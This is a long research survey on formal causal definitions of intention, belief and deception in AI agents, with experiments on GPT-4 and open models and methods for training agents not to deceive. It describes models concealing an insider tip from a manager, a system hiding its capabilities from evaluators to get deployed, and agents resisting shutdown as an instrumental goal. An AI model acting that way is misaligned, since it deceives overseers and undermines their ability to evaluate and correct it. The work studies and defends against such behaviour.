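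An intervention fixes a variable or replaces its rule. For example, we can model a user who is immune to addictive content by replacing the rule for watching with one where the user watches only what matches their preference.

Ward and colleagues allow just one decision, though it can be the choice of a policy for a long task. They use their models to represent either the world as the agent believes it to be, which is what matters for its intentions, or the world as it is, which an observer can experiment on.

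### Three steps to a definition

In the first version of the definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still set the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

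The test applies to particular outcomes of a variable. For example, a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it, and the patient dies. The surgeon did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would be no more attractive if the patient were guaranteed to die without it. But the surgeon would have no reason to operate if survival were guaranteed without surgery, so it intended the patient to survive.

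Agents often have several reasons for one action, and the first version can fail to count any of them as intended. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, though none of these alone would be enough to make her give. The charity also puts her on its mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 40 to her and the donation costs 60. Donating is then worth 120 − 60 = 60. If she were guaranteed one of the benefits without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 40. She would still donate, so under the first version she intends none of the three.

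If she were guaranteed two of the benefits, keeping her money would be worth 80, which is better than donating. The second version therefore lets an agent intend an outcome as part of a set. Guaranteeing the whole set must make another action at least as good, and guaranteeing only some of the set must not. Each benefit belongs to a pair that meets this condition. The mailing list belongs to no such set, because removing it from a set makes no difference.

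The condition can also exclude real reasons. Suppose the two large benefits of donating are worth 50 each, the tax deduction is worth 5, and donating costs 20. Donating is then worth 85. If the two large benefits are guaranteed either way, keeping the money is worth 100, and no minimal set includes the deduction. The deduction is a small reason to donate, but the definition treats it the same way as the mailing list.

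The third step deals with outcomes that occur by luck. A spy in an enemy navy sends signals to lead submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or to the west. She intends them to go east in the settings where the minefield is in the east, and west in the others. In some settings her signal never arrives and the submarines pick a direction at random. If they happen to enter the minefield, she gets what she wanted, but she did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever she sent. The final version therefore guarantees an outcome only in some settings, and the set of settings must also be minimal.

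### The subjective definition

Let π be the policy the agent follows, and let π′ be an alternative from a reference set of policies it could have followed instead. Write U for its total utility. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each variable in Y a set of settings (with e among the settings for O), such that:

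1. E<sub>π</sub>[U] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[U, with Y guaranteed];
2. no smaller set of variables within Y satisfies this inequality; and
3. no smaller sets of settings satisfy it.

"With Y guaranteed" means that, in the chosen settings, each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π. The left side is what the agent expects from the policy it chose, and the right side is what it would expect from the alternative if those outcomes were guaranteed. Both expectations use the agent's own model of the world, which is why Ward and colleagues call this intention subjective.

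Suppose the recommender always shows addictive content. The user always watches, so the expected utility is 1. Always showing comedy has an expected utility of 0.5, because users who prefer drama don't watch it. If we guarantee that the user watches in the drama setting, always showing comedy also yields 1 and the inequality holds. The inequality fails without the guarantee, so the set of settings is minimal. The recommender therefore intentionally causes the user to watch when the user prefers drama. It does not do so when the user prefers comedy, at least in comparison with this alternative, since that user would have watched the comedy anyway.

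Other alternatives give other answers:

| Alternative policy | Its expected utility | Settings in which the recommender intentionally causes watching |
|---|---|---|
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | Drama |
| Always show drama | 0.5 | Comedy |
| Always show the genre the user does not prefer | 0 | Both |
| Always show the genre the user prefers | 1 | Neither |

The last row makes sense as a comparison, although it looks odd. Watch time cannot be the reason the recommender shows addictive content rather than what the user prefers, because both policies achieve the full watch time. If the reference set contains several policies, the recommender counts as having the intention if at least one of them satisfies the conditions.

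The agent's beliefs matter for judging intention in a case that goes back to Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are two variables, and the pedestrian's death does not serve his goal. A model of the actual world would have one variable for both and could wrongly imply that he intended to kill his uncle this way.

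### The definition it repairs

The reference set comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). In one example, a man can take a job that impresses his girlfriend, take one that pleases his parents, or not work. Both jobs pay $1,000. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, and pleasing his parents 2, while working itself is worth −1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7 in total. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because not working would be at least as good only if both outcomes were guaranteed anyway (5 + 3 = 8). Compared with the second job, which is worth 6, he intends only to impress her, because guaranteeing that outcome would be enough to make the second job at least as good. These results seem right to me only as answers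 to two different questions, why he works and why he chooses the first job over the second.

 

Putting every available option into the reference set can make Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition miss an effect that the agent intends. Suppose Daniel, a philanthropist, chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run, so his choice is worth 8 and the other programme 6. Guaranteeing the five schools raises the other programme to 9, while guaranteeing the four clinics leaves every alternative below 8. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with the best alternative in the set, so their definition would imply that he intends to support only schools. They avoid this by comparing his choice only with doing nothing. Ward and colleagues test one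 alternative at a time, so on their definition Daniel intends to support both schools and clinics as long as doing nothing is among his options.

Ward and colleagues' definition mainly corrects how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treats particular outcomes. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect that variable, by a test much like the one above, the value is possible given its action, and no other possible value has a higher expected utility. Suppose that the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, that this is the best possible result for the recommender, and that nothing the recommender does affects it. By this definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep and does not intend the user to watch while awake. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the user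 to watch while awake and does not intend the user to fall asleep.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed that their definition sounds odd when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who buys a lottery ticket would count as intending to win the $5,000,000 top prize, though it seems more natural to say that they hope to win it.

### Causes, means and ends

The structural functions of a causal model determine what the gardener would have believed if the householder had not lied, which BIC left undetermined. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

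Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain the technical term "actual cause" with an example. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy would have thrown his rock and broken the bottle anyway, but Suzy's throw still caused it to break. Her throw counts as a cause under the definition because, holding fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, the bottle would not have broken without it.

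The theorem holds because the set of settings is minimal. If the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome in some setting, then guaranteeing the outcome there adds nothing, and that setting can't belong to a minimal set. So in every setting where an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the alternative would have changed it. This is a stronger condition than actual causation. When Suzy knows that Billy will throw if she doesn't, she does not intentionally cause the bottle to break, although her throw is an actual cause.

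The definition also counts the means to a goal as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. If any of these were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so it intends them all. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals and worry in particular about agents that resist being switched off in order to achieve another goal.

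Under an earlier formal notion, an agent with an optimal policy has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it would gain or lose from being able to control that variable separately from its other effects. Intention concerns why the agent chose its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that both notions have the same graphical criterion, a path of arrows from the decision through the outcome to a utility variable. In Bob's graph, no arrow leads from Alice's car to his utility, so he can't intend to destroy the car. The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. If Bob felt guilty about the car, there would be such a path, but he still wouldn't be burning the garage in order to destroy the car.

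The definition has more trouble with ends than with means. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student studies, which lowers her utility by 1, and gets good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each, so studying is worth 19. If the job alone is guaranteed, not studying is worth 10, which is less than studying. If the grades are guaranteed, so is the job, and not studying is worth 20. The only minimal set therefore contains just the grades, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get a job. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result, so their repair does not help here.

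Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's solution is to add a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment and attach the value of good grades to that. If she were guaranteed both the accomplishment and the job, not studying would be just as good as studying. Guaranteeing only one of them would not be enough, so she intends both. But this means that her intentions depend on which variables the modeller includes.

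They find the same dependence in a version of the trolley problem where the trolley will stop before killing five people only if it hits one man. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, that person intends his death.

### What the law would require

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes requirements for intention from criminal law, so that what a developer counts as intent has some chance of matching what a court would decide. An algorithm can have intentions at all only if it can choose between actions, predict their results with a causal model of its own, and prefer some states of the world to others. Ashton lists ten such conditions and then twelve requirements for the definition itself. The most important for comparing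 the formal accounts are these:

- The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result, judged by its own model of the world.
- The result need not be likely. An assassin who takes a very long shot and hits has still intended to kill.
- Whoever intends an end also intends the necessary means. An English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt an official.
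- Intent does not depend on success.
- Side effects can be intended "obliquely" if they are almost certain.

Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets most of these, and they deliberately leave out the last. Suppose a man puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the plane's insurance. By their definition, the passengers' deaths are a side effect, since he would plant the bomb even if the passengers were going to die anyway. Ashton's definition of oblique intent covers the deaths because they are almost certain if the bomb goes off, even if the bomb probably won't go off. English law can treat this kind of intent as sufficient for murder. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds it to two counterfactual definitions, including Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

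Ashton's own definition of direct intent distinguishes less clearly between intended results and side effects. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. But an agent counts as aiming at a result if another available action was less likely to cause it. Read literally, this means Bob aimed to destroy Alice's car, because he could have left the garage alone.

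The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed a different test, by which an agent intends those effects whose absence would make it consider the action a failure. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies this test to machines that learn by trial and error without planning ahead. Bob's plan would not fail if the car survived, so by both tests he did not intend to destroy it. The results may differ for Alice. With benefits worth 40 each, her donation would still be worthwhile without the tax deduction, so she might not call it a failure, but by Ward and colleagues' definition she intended to get the deduction.

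### Inferring intention from behaviour

The subjective definition is hard to apply to real AI systems, because it requires knowing what they believe and value. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that does not refer to utility and that an observer can test. They describe a system by a policy oracle, which gives the policy the system would follow under each possible intervention on its environment. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if it would change its policy when a set of outcomes including that one is guaranteed in some set of settings. Both sets must again be minimal.

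Many systems change what they do when their environment changes, so this is very permissive. A thermostat that turns off the heating when the room is guaranteed to be warm seems to qualify. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as maximising utility. They prove that the two definitions coincide if:

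1. the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every intervention; and
2. it departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility.

The proof uses the fact that guaranteeing the outcomes of π does not change the value of π. Suppose that the agent switches from π to π′ once the outcomes are guaranteed, but that it had no subjective intention to cause them. Then π is worth strictly more than π′ with the guarantee, so the agent has switched to a worse policy, which contradicts the first assumption. In the other direction, a subjective intention means that π′ with the guarantee is at least as good as π. If it is better, an optimal agent switches. If the two are equal, the agent switches by the second assumption.

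The recommender example shows why the second assumption is needed. If watching is guaranteed in the drama setting, always showing comedy and always showing addictive content are both worth 1. A recommender indifferent between them might keep showing addictive content, so an observer would miss its intention.

The theorem also uses a single model for both definitions, so it supports inferences from behaviour only if the observer's model matches the agent's, which it does not in Louis's case.

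### Tests on CoinRun agents and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural definition to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on this version learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when researchers put it elsewhere. Placing the coin directly in front of such an agent did not change its behaviour, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was placed in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. They did not check every minimal set, which would be infeasible, so the first result strictly shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

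Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They added a sentence to a prompt saying that some outcome was guaranteed, and checked whether the meaning of GPT-4's reply changed. In one case, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help.

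In another case, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, and stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana but kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then "banana", as one would expect if it intended the means as well as the end.

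A translation request gave a more doubtful result. GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. GPT-4 changed its behaviour when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so a naive application of the test implies that it had intended the user to learn to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. On the first, GPT-4 did not recognise what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. In that case, its model of the situation differed from the observer's, as Louis's did, and it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. On the second, GPT-4 knew their purpose all along, and the word "C-4" changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, so it may have intended to pass on the knowledge.

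On either reading, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome but also changed what GPT-4 observed, and perhaps what it wanted, while the formal definition changes only the outcome. The heart attack example raises a milder form of the same worry, since aspirin may be better advice for someone who is already getting help. It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy in a language model. GPT-4's trained parameters stayed the same, so one could say that it followed a single policy and received different inputs. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the terms "agent" and "policy" may not fit language models precisely.

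### Related experiments since 2025

Later researchers have used both the definition and the general idea of the test. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition but assesses intent at the design level, treating an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. Intent at this level is easier to document, but it seems to be the designer's rather than the system's.

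Experiments on newer models mostly remove the agent's influence over an outcome instead of guaranteeing it. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes a game in which a model sends another player a message about what it will do. One condition changes the order of turns so that the message can no longer affect the other player's choice. A rational agent then has less reason to mislead, so the relevant measure is how much less often the model's message and action disagree.

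Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a test closer to Ward and colleagues' on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played a trading system that had bought shares after a tip about a merger and then had to tell its manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. In one version Amy knew only what the model reported, and in the other she had already seen the tip. In the second version, concealment can't change what Amy believes, because she already knows the truth. The same would be true under Ward and colleagues' guarantee, except that Amy would hold the false belief whatever the model said. If a model conceals the tip in order to mislead her, it should be less inclined to do so when she already knows about it.

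Shkolnikov measured the models' preference between the two answers before either was selected, so that a random choice of words could not be mistaken for a change in preference. With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was on average 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not know than when she did. The size of the difference depended strongly on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point for negatively framed ones. Amy's ignorance increased the preference in every case, but someone who used only negative questions would have found almost no sign that Qwen was trying to mislead her.

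Shkolnikov also told the models that their objective was to maximise quarterly returns, and varied whether concealment would preserve or forfeit the gains from the trade. If the models concealed the tip to increase returns, this instruction should have made them conceal less when concealment would forfeit the gains. Instead, for positively framed questions, it increased concealment in both conditions, by 12 and 3 points in Gemma and by 9 and 4 in Qwen. This suggests that returns were not the models' only reason for concealing the tip, but the evidence is weak because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard in exactly these conditions.

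*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) infers "deceptive intention" from a model's systematic tendency to err in one direction, without changing any outcome. Under this measure, a strong tendency counts as a sign of a hidden goal, but not as enough to establish deception. Shkolnikov objects that the tendency could also come from ordinary limits on the model's abilities, and that nobody has shown that the model gains anything by misleading the user.

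## Belief and deception defined by behaviour in causal games

A causal model with a single decision can represent why the householder packed the bag, but it includes the gardener only as part of her surroundings. To represent what he believed, the model has to treat him as an agent who sees the bag and decides what to do. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a framework with several agents and defines belief, intention and deception for all of them. It starts from Carson's version of the philosophical definition of deception.

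### Adding agents to a causal model

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) introduced structural causal games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a structural causal game as a structural causal model in which some variables are reserved for the decisions and utilities of particular agents. Each of these variables belongs to one agent. In the householder's case, an information link runs from her decision to pack by the window to the gardener's decision whether to break in, and his decision affects the utility of both.

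Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary causal model. Each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the usual assumption is that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could do better by changing only its own policy. A game can have more than one Nash equilibrium.

Other agents also complicate interventions, because they may find out about them and adapt. Hammond and colleagues use the example of a worker who can go to university to show a firm that they are hard-working. If someone sends the worker to university without the firm's knowledge, the firm treats the degree as it always has. If the firm knows that a lottery decides who goes, a degree is no longer evidence of hard work, and the firm's best policy is to offer the worker a job either way. The tests for belief and intention depend on how an agent would adapt to a change, so the agent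 must learn of the change before it chooses its policy. Following *Discovering Agents* (2022), Sahbane and colleagues build this adaptation into their definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

### Belief as acceptance

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli define belief by behaviour so that the definition works for systems that learn. In the model by Sarkadi and colleagues, the agents have beliefs because a programmer wrote them in. A trained agent may have only a policy, and it is contentious whether AI systems have minds to which beliefs can be ascribed. Ward et al. also argue that acceptance is what matters when agents have reasons to influence each other's behaviour. For example, the householder needs the gardener to come on Saturday, and her plan works however confident he is when he climbs through the window.

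On their definition, an agent believes p if:

1. it acts as though it knew that p is true; and
2. it would have acted differently had it known that p is false.

To apply this, we add an information link from p to the agent's decision and work out what the agent would do if it could observe whether p is true. The gardener breaks in, as he would if he could see that the house was empty, but he would stay away if he could see the householder in the kitchen. So he believes that the house is empty, even if he would have put the probability at only 60 per cent. The postman delivers the letters whether or not anyone is home, so he has no belief about it under this definition, though he may well have one that his behaviour doesn't reveal.

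An agent cannot believe both p and its negation. It would have to act as it would on observing p and also as it would on observing not-p, but the second condition requires these actions to differ. Nor can an agent have a false belief about something it directly observes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* reports both results from a longer paper that Ward, Toni and Belardinelli wrote with Tom Everitt. BIC needed an axiom to keep beliefs consistent, but in causal games consistency follows from the definition of belief. Agents in BIC also believe every logical truth, while an agent in a causal game believes only propositions that would affect what it does.

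### The definition of deception

With belief and intention in place, a deceiver deceives a target about p if:

1. the deceiver intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes p, and p is false; and
3. the deceiver does not believe p.

Here, an agent intends an effect if it would have decided differently had the effect been guaranteed. This is an earlier form of the notion of intention in the previous section. The first clause mentions the target's decision, while the philosophical definition mentions only a belief.

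This clause also adds the causal link that BIC lacked. If the gardener believes the muddled neighbour and ignores the householder's lie, he would break in whatever she said. If she knows this, bringing about the break-in can't be her reason for lying, so she has not deceived him.

### The war game

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's main example adapts a signalling game from economics. The deceiver is an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. Only the deceiver knows whether it is strong or weak. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack.

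The deceiver gains 2 if the target does not attack, and 1 for taking its preferred action, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. The target gains 1 if it attacks a weak army or leaves a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise.

In one Nash equilibrium, the deceiver always defends and the target attacks only if the deceiver retreats. The target can't improve on this because an army that always defends is still strong with probability 0.9, so not attacking gives the target an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for attacking.

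The deceiver can't do better either. If it always defends, it gets 3 when strong and 2 when weak, or 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. The honest policy is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. It also yields 3 when the deceiver is strong, but a weak deceiver that retreats suffers an attack and gets only 1, so the average is 2.8. The payoffs also give values for the two remaining policies, and for all four if the target were certain not to attack:

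| Deceiver's policy | Expected utility | Expected utility if no attack were guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak (honest) | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Retreat if strong, defend if weak | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Now suppose that the deceiver is weak and defends. Let p be "the deceiver is strong".

*The deceiver intends the target's decision.* If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the honest policy would be worth 3.0, more than the 2.9 from always defending, so the deceiver would switch to it. Its reason for always defending is therefore to stop the target from attacking. The guarantee matters only when the deceiver is weak, because a strong deceiver that follows the honest policy is safe anyway. By the definition in the previous section, the deceiver intentionally prevents an attack when it is weak but not when it is strong,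 at least compared with the honest policy.

*The target has a false belief.* The target does not attack. It would do the same if it knew that the deceiver was strong, but it would attack if it knew that the deceiver was weak. So it believes p, and p is false. Its credence in p was 0.9 before it saw the army defend and is still 0.9 afterwards, so it is not wrong about the odds. It has a false belief only in the sense that it acts as if it were certain of p.

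*The deceiver does not believe p.* A weak deceiver that defends acts just as it would if it were strong, so it meets the first condition for believing that it is strong. It fails the second condition because it knows that it is weak and still defends. Without the second condition, the definition would imply that the deceiver believes it is strong.

The same reasoning implies that the deceiver does not believe it is weak, although it has just observed that it is. Its behaviour doesn't depend on its strength, so under this definition it has no belief about its strength. The choice of Carson's version therefore matters, because the traditional definition requires the deceiver to believe that p is false, and with this notion of belief the weak army would deceive nobody.

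The game has another equilibrium, in which the army always retreats and the target attacks only an army that defends. This equilibrium is odd because a weak army could never gain by defending. As before, the target falsely believes that a weak army is strong. But a weak army now retreats because it prefers to, and no other policy would be as good for the army even if it were guaranteed safety when weak. The army therefore does not intend the target's decision, so it does not deceive the target.

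### Misleading without deceiving

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli use two more cases to check that the definition excludes agents who mislead others without deceiving them. In one, a submarine sends another the location of a minefield. The sender is honest, but noise garbles the signal, and the receiver forms a false belief about where the mines are. The sender does not share this belief, so the second and third clauses hold, but the intention is missing. The sender wanted to influence the receiver's course, but an agent intends only the best outcome it can bring about, which here was a course around the mines.

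In the other case, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate says a ball was in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to believe the call, and the player does, so the umpire has intentionally caused a false belief. But the umpire believes it too, because they made the call they would have made if they had known the ball was in, and would have called it out if they had known it was out.

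A thought experiment by Shkolnikov shows that the 2023 definition of deception depends on what an agent would have done in other circumstances. A system tosses one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another for whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This is not deception under the 2023 definition, even if the user ends up with a false belief, because the coins would fall the same way if the user's decision were guaranteed. Someone who looked only at the outcome could still call it deceit.

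| Case | Intends the other's decision | Other agent has a false belief | Does not share the belief | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak army that always defends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong army that always defends | No | No | Yes | No |
| Weak army that always retreats | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Submarine with a noisy signal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistaken umpire | Yes | Yes | No | No |

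### Training agents not to deceive

The definition refers only to policies and outcomes, so a program can check whether it is met. In 2023, Sahbane and colleagues used it to compare two ways of training an agent not to deceive, in the war game and a betting game.

In the betting game, the target bets on a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The deceiver sees this number and reports a number to the target. The deceiver usually gains if the target bets correctly, but with probability 0.1 it can gain more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). Its best policy is to tell the truth except on these occasions, when it reports the next number. The target should still bet on the reported number, since the reports are true nine times out of ten.

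Suppose the number is 0 and the deceiver says 1. The target bets on 1, so it believes the number is 1. The deceiver doesn't believe this, because it would have said 2 if the number had been 1 on such an occasion. Unlike the weak army, the deceiver doesn't even act as though the false proposition were true.

One training method, called path-specific objectives, removes the arrow from the deceiver's decision to the target's during training, so the deceiver learns as if it had no influence on the target. Another, called shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe and lets the agent adopt a better policy only if that policy passes a check for deception. The check searches every setting for one in which all the clauses hold.

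| Training | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
| Removing the path | Not deceptive, best honest policy | Not deceptive, worse than the best honest policy |
| Checking the policy | Not deceptive, best honest policy | Not deceptive, best honest policy |

Removing the path works in the war game because the deceiver still gains 1 for its preferred action, so it learns the honest policy. In the betting game, everything the deceiver gains depends on the target's bet, so without the path no policy is better than any other and it learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method also prevents an agent from teaching, persuading or coordinating with anyone.

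Sahbane and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. The games are so simple that anyone can find the best policies without training. Each game lasts one step, and the target's policy never changes. Checking every setting may become infeasible in larger games, where a program might have to sample settings instead. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and they do not know whether it reliably finds good policies.

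A safe starting policy matters more than they suggest, because the check also uses that policy as the alternative when it tests for intention. If the starting policy in the war game were "always defend", the check would compare that policy with itself. The deceiver could then do equally well without any guarantee, so it would be judged not to have intended the target's decision and would pass as honest. The check also covers only the proposition p it is given, so an agent that passes may still be deceiving the target about another proposition.

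### A test for regulating research

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* uses the definition to decide which research projects fall under its proposed scheme for deceptive AI. The scheme has four risk levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Each project it covers gets a score from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, including the severity of the possible harm and whether it is reversible, and the highest score sets the project's level.

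The definition suits this purpose because evaluators can test it by changing a system's inputs, without making claims about its inner states. It also covers deception by true statements. In one project at the highest level, a system drafted amendments to real US bills and phrased them to hide which company would benefit, while keeping them literally accurate.

A harder case is Cicero, a Meta system that played the negotiation game Diplomacy against 82 people in 40 games. Its developers trained it on a truthful subset of game data, but when it planned to attack another player, a filter removed messages that would have revealed the plan. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* counts this as deception and places the project at the second level. This seems right because the messages were filtered for their strategic value, and Cicero would have had less reason to hide an attack that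 was certain to succeed.

The paper also holds that Cicero deceived the players about being human. This is harder to reconcile with the requirement that deception be intentional. The researchers decided not to tell the players that it was an AI, and for the deception to be intentional, Cicero would need to have chosen its messages in order to pass as human.

When the paper restates the definition for algorithms, it adds that a deceptive algorithm's behaviour "would differ if φ were actually true", where φ is the false proposition. The army that always defends would behave the same if it were strong, so this version excludes the example that Ward, Toni and Belardinelli built their definition around. The paper also argues that borderline cases of belief disappear with algorithms because the developer determines which propositions an algorithm operates on. This may be true of hand-written programs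 but not of trained networks, and learning systems were the reason for defining belief by behaviour.

### Limits of the definition

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge two limitations, one of which is that an agent's behaviour may not be enough to identify its beliefs and intentions. In the war game, for example, nothing the army does reveals that it knows it is weak.

All-or-nothing belief may also measure deception less precisely than a continuous quantity would. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a continuous measure called belief misalignment. It takes the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth at the end of a conversation, subtracts the distance at the start, and divides by the number of things the deceiver said. This distinguishes a small deception from a large one, but in the war game the misalignment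 is zero, because the target's credence that the army is strong is 0.9 both before and after the army defends. An honest army would have retreated and brought the credence down to 0. The measure misses this because it compares the target's beliefs with what they were before, and not with what they would have been if the deceiver had been honest.

The framework has a further limitation, which Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) aim to remove in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. Causal games are based on game diagrams that assume all the agents have correct prior beliefs about the game and about one another, and that this is common knowledge. In the war game, for example, the target does not know whether the army is strong, but it knows the odds and the payoffs. These diagrams cannot represent an agent that misunderstands the whole situation.

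The paper's example is an AI system under evaluation. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and can report its capabilities truthfully or not. It gains 1 if the evaluator deploys it and loses 1 if not. The evaluator is testing for honesty, already knows how capable the system is, and will deploy it only if it reports truthfully. But the system thinks that this is a test for dangerous capabilities, that the evaluator can learn about them only from its report, and that a report of low capabilities will get it deployed. So it hides its high capabilities, and the evaluator, who knows the report is false, does not deploy it.

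The system is trying to deceive the evaluator but is mistaken about what the evaluator knows. This does not count as deception under the three clauses, because the evaluator has no false belief. Neither the evaluator's game nor the one the system thinks it is playing has an equilibrium in which the two behave this way. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore give each agent its own model of the game, which includes a model of the other agents' beliefs, and so on to any depth. They also define a version with limited depth, which they consider more realistic. In this version, an agent at the bottom level treats the others' policies as fixed and works out its best response, and each level above responds to the one below.

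Their models restore the nested beliefs that modal logic had from the start, and add probabilities and reasons for acting. They do not use these models to define deception.

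## Definitions that leave out the deceiver's beliefs and intentions

The causal-game definition tests for beliefs and intentions by looking at behaviour, but it still requires the deceiver to have an intention. Some researchers would rather leave the deceiver's beliefs and intentions out of the definition, mainly because the harm is the same with or without them. Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that a system able to talk voters into supporting an authoritarian, or its operators into connecting it to other computers, is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head".

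Tarsney adds that people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, and that even if everyone agreed they do, it would be hard to tell which ones. People can judge one another's beliefs because they can introspect and have a long shared experience of human minds, but neither helps much with a language model. A definition can't always rely on the intentions of the people behind the system instead. When a model invents a slander about a real person, nobody meant to deceive anyone. A campaign may also send voters misleading messages written by a model without anyone on the staff knowing what is in them.

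*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, works from conversation transcripts, which do not reveal intent. It therefore counts any material claim as deceptive if the claim conflicts with the audit's reference documents or goes beyond what they support. If a system claims to have checked a file it never opened, that claim would count as deceptive regardless of what the system was trying to do or whether anyone believed it.

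### Signals that benefit the deceiver

Biologists who study animal signals had already met this difficulty. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapt a definition from the biologists Searcy and Nowicki. A deceiver deceives a target if:

1. the target registers something, Y, from the deceiver, which may be the withholding of a signal;
2. the target responds in a way that benefits the deceiver and is appropriate if Y means X; and
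3. X is not the case.

Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception excludes withheld signals, which matter mostly between animals that cooperate. Kenton and colleagues include withheld signals because people want AI systems to cooperate with them.

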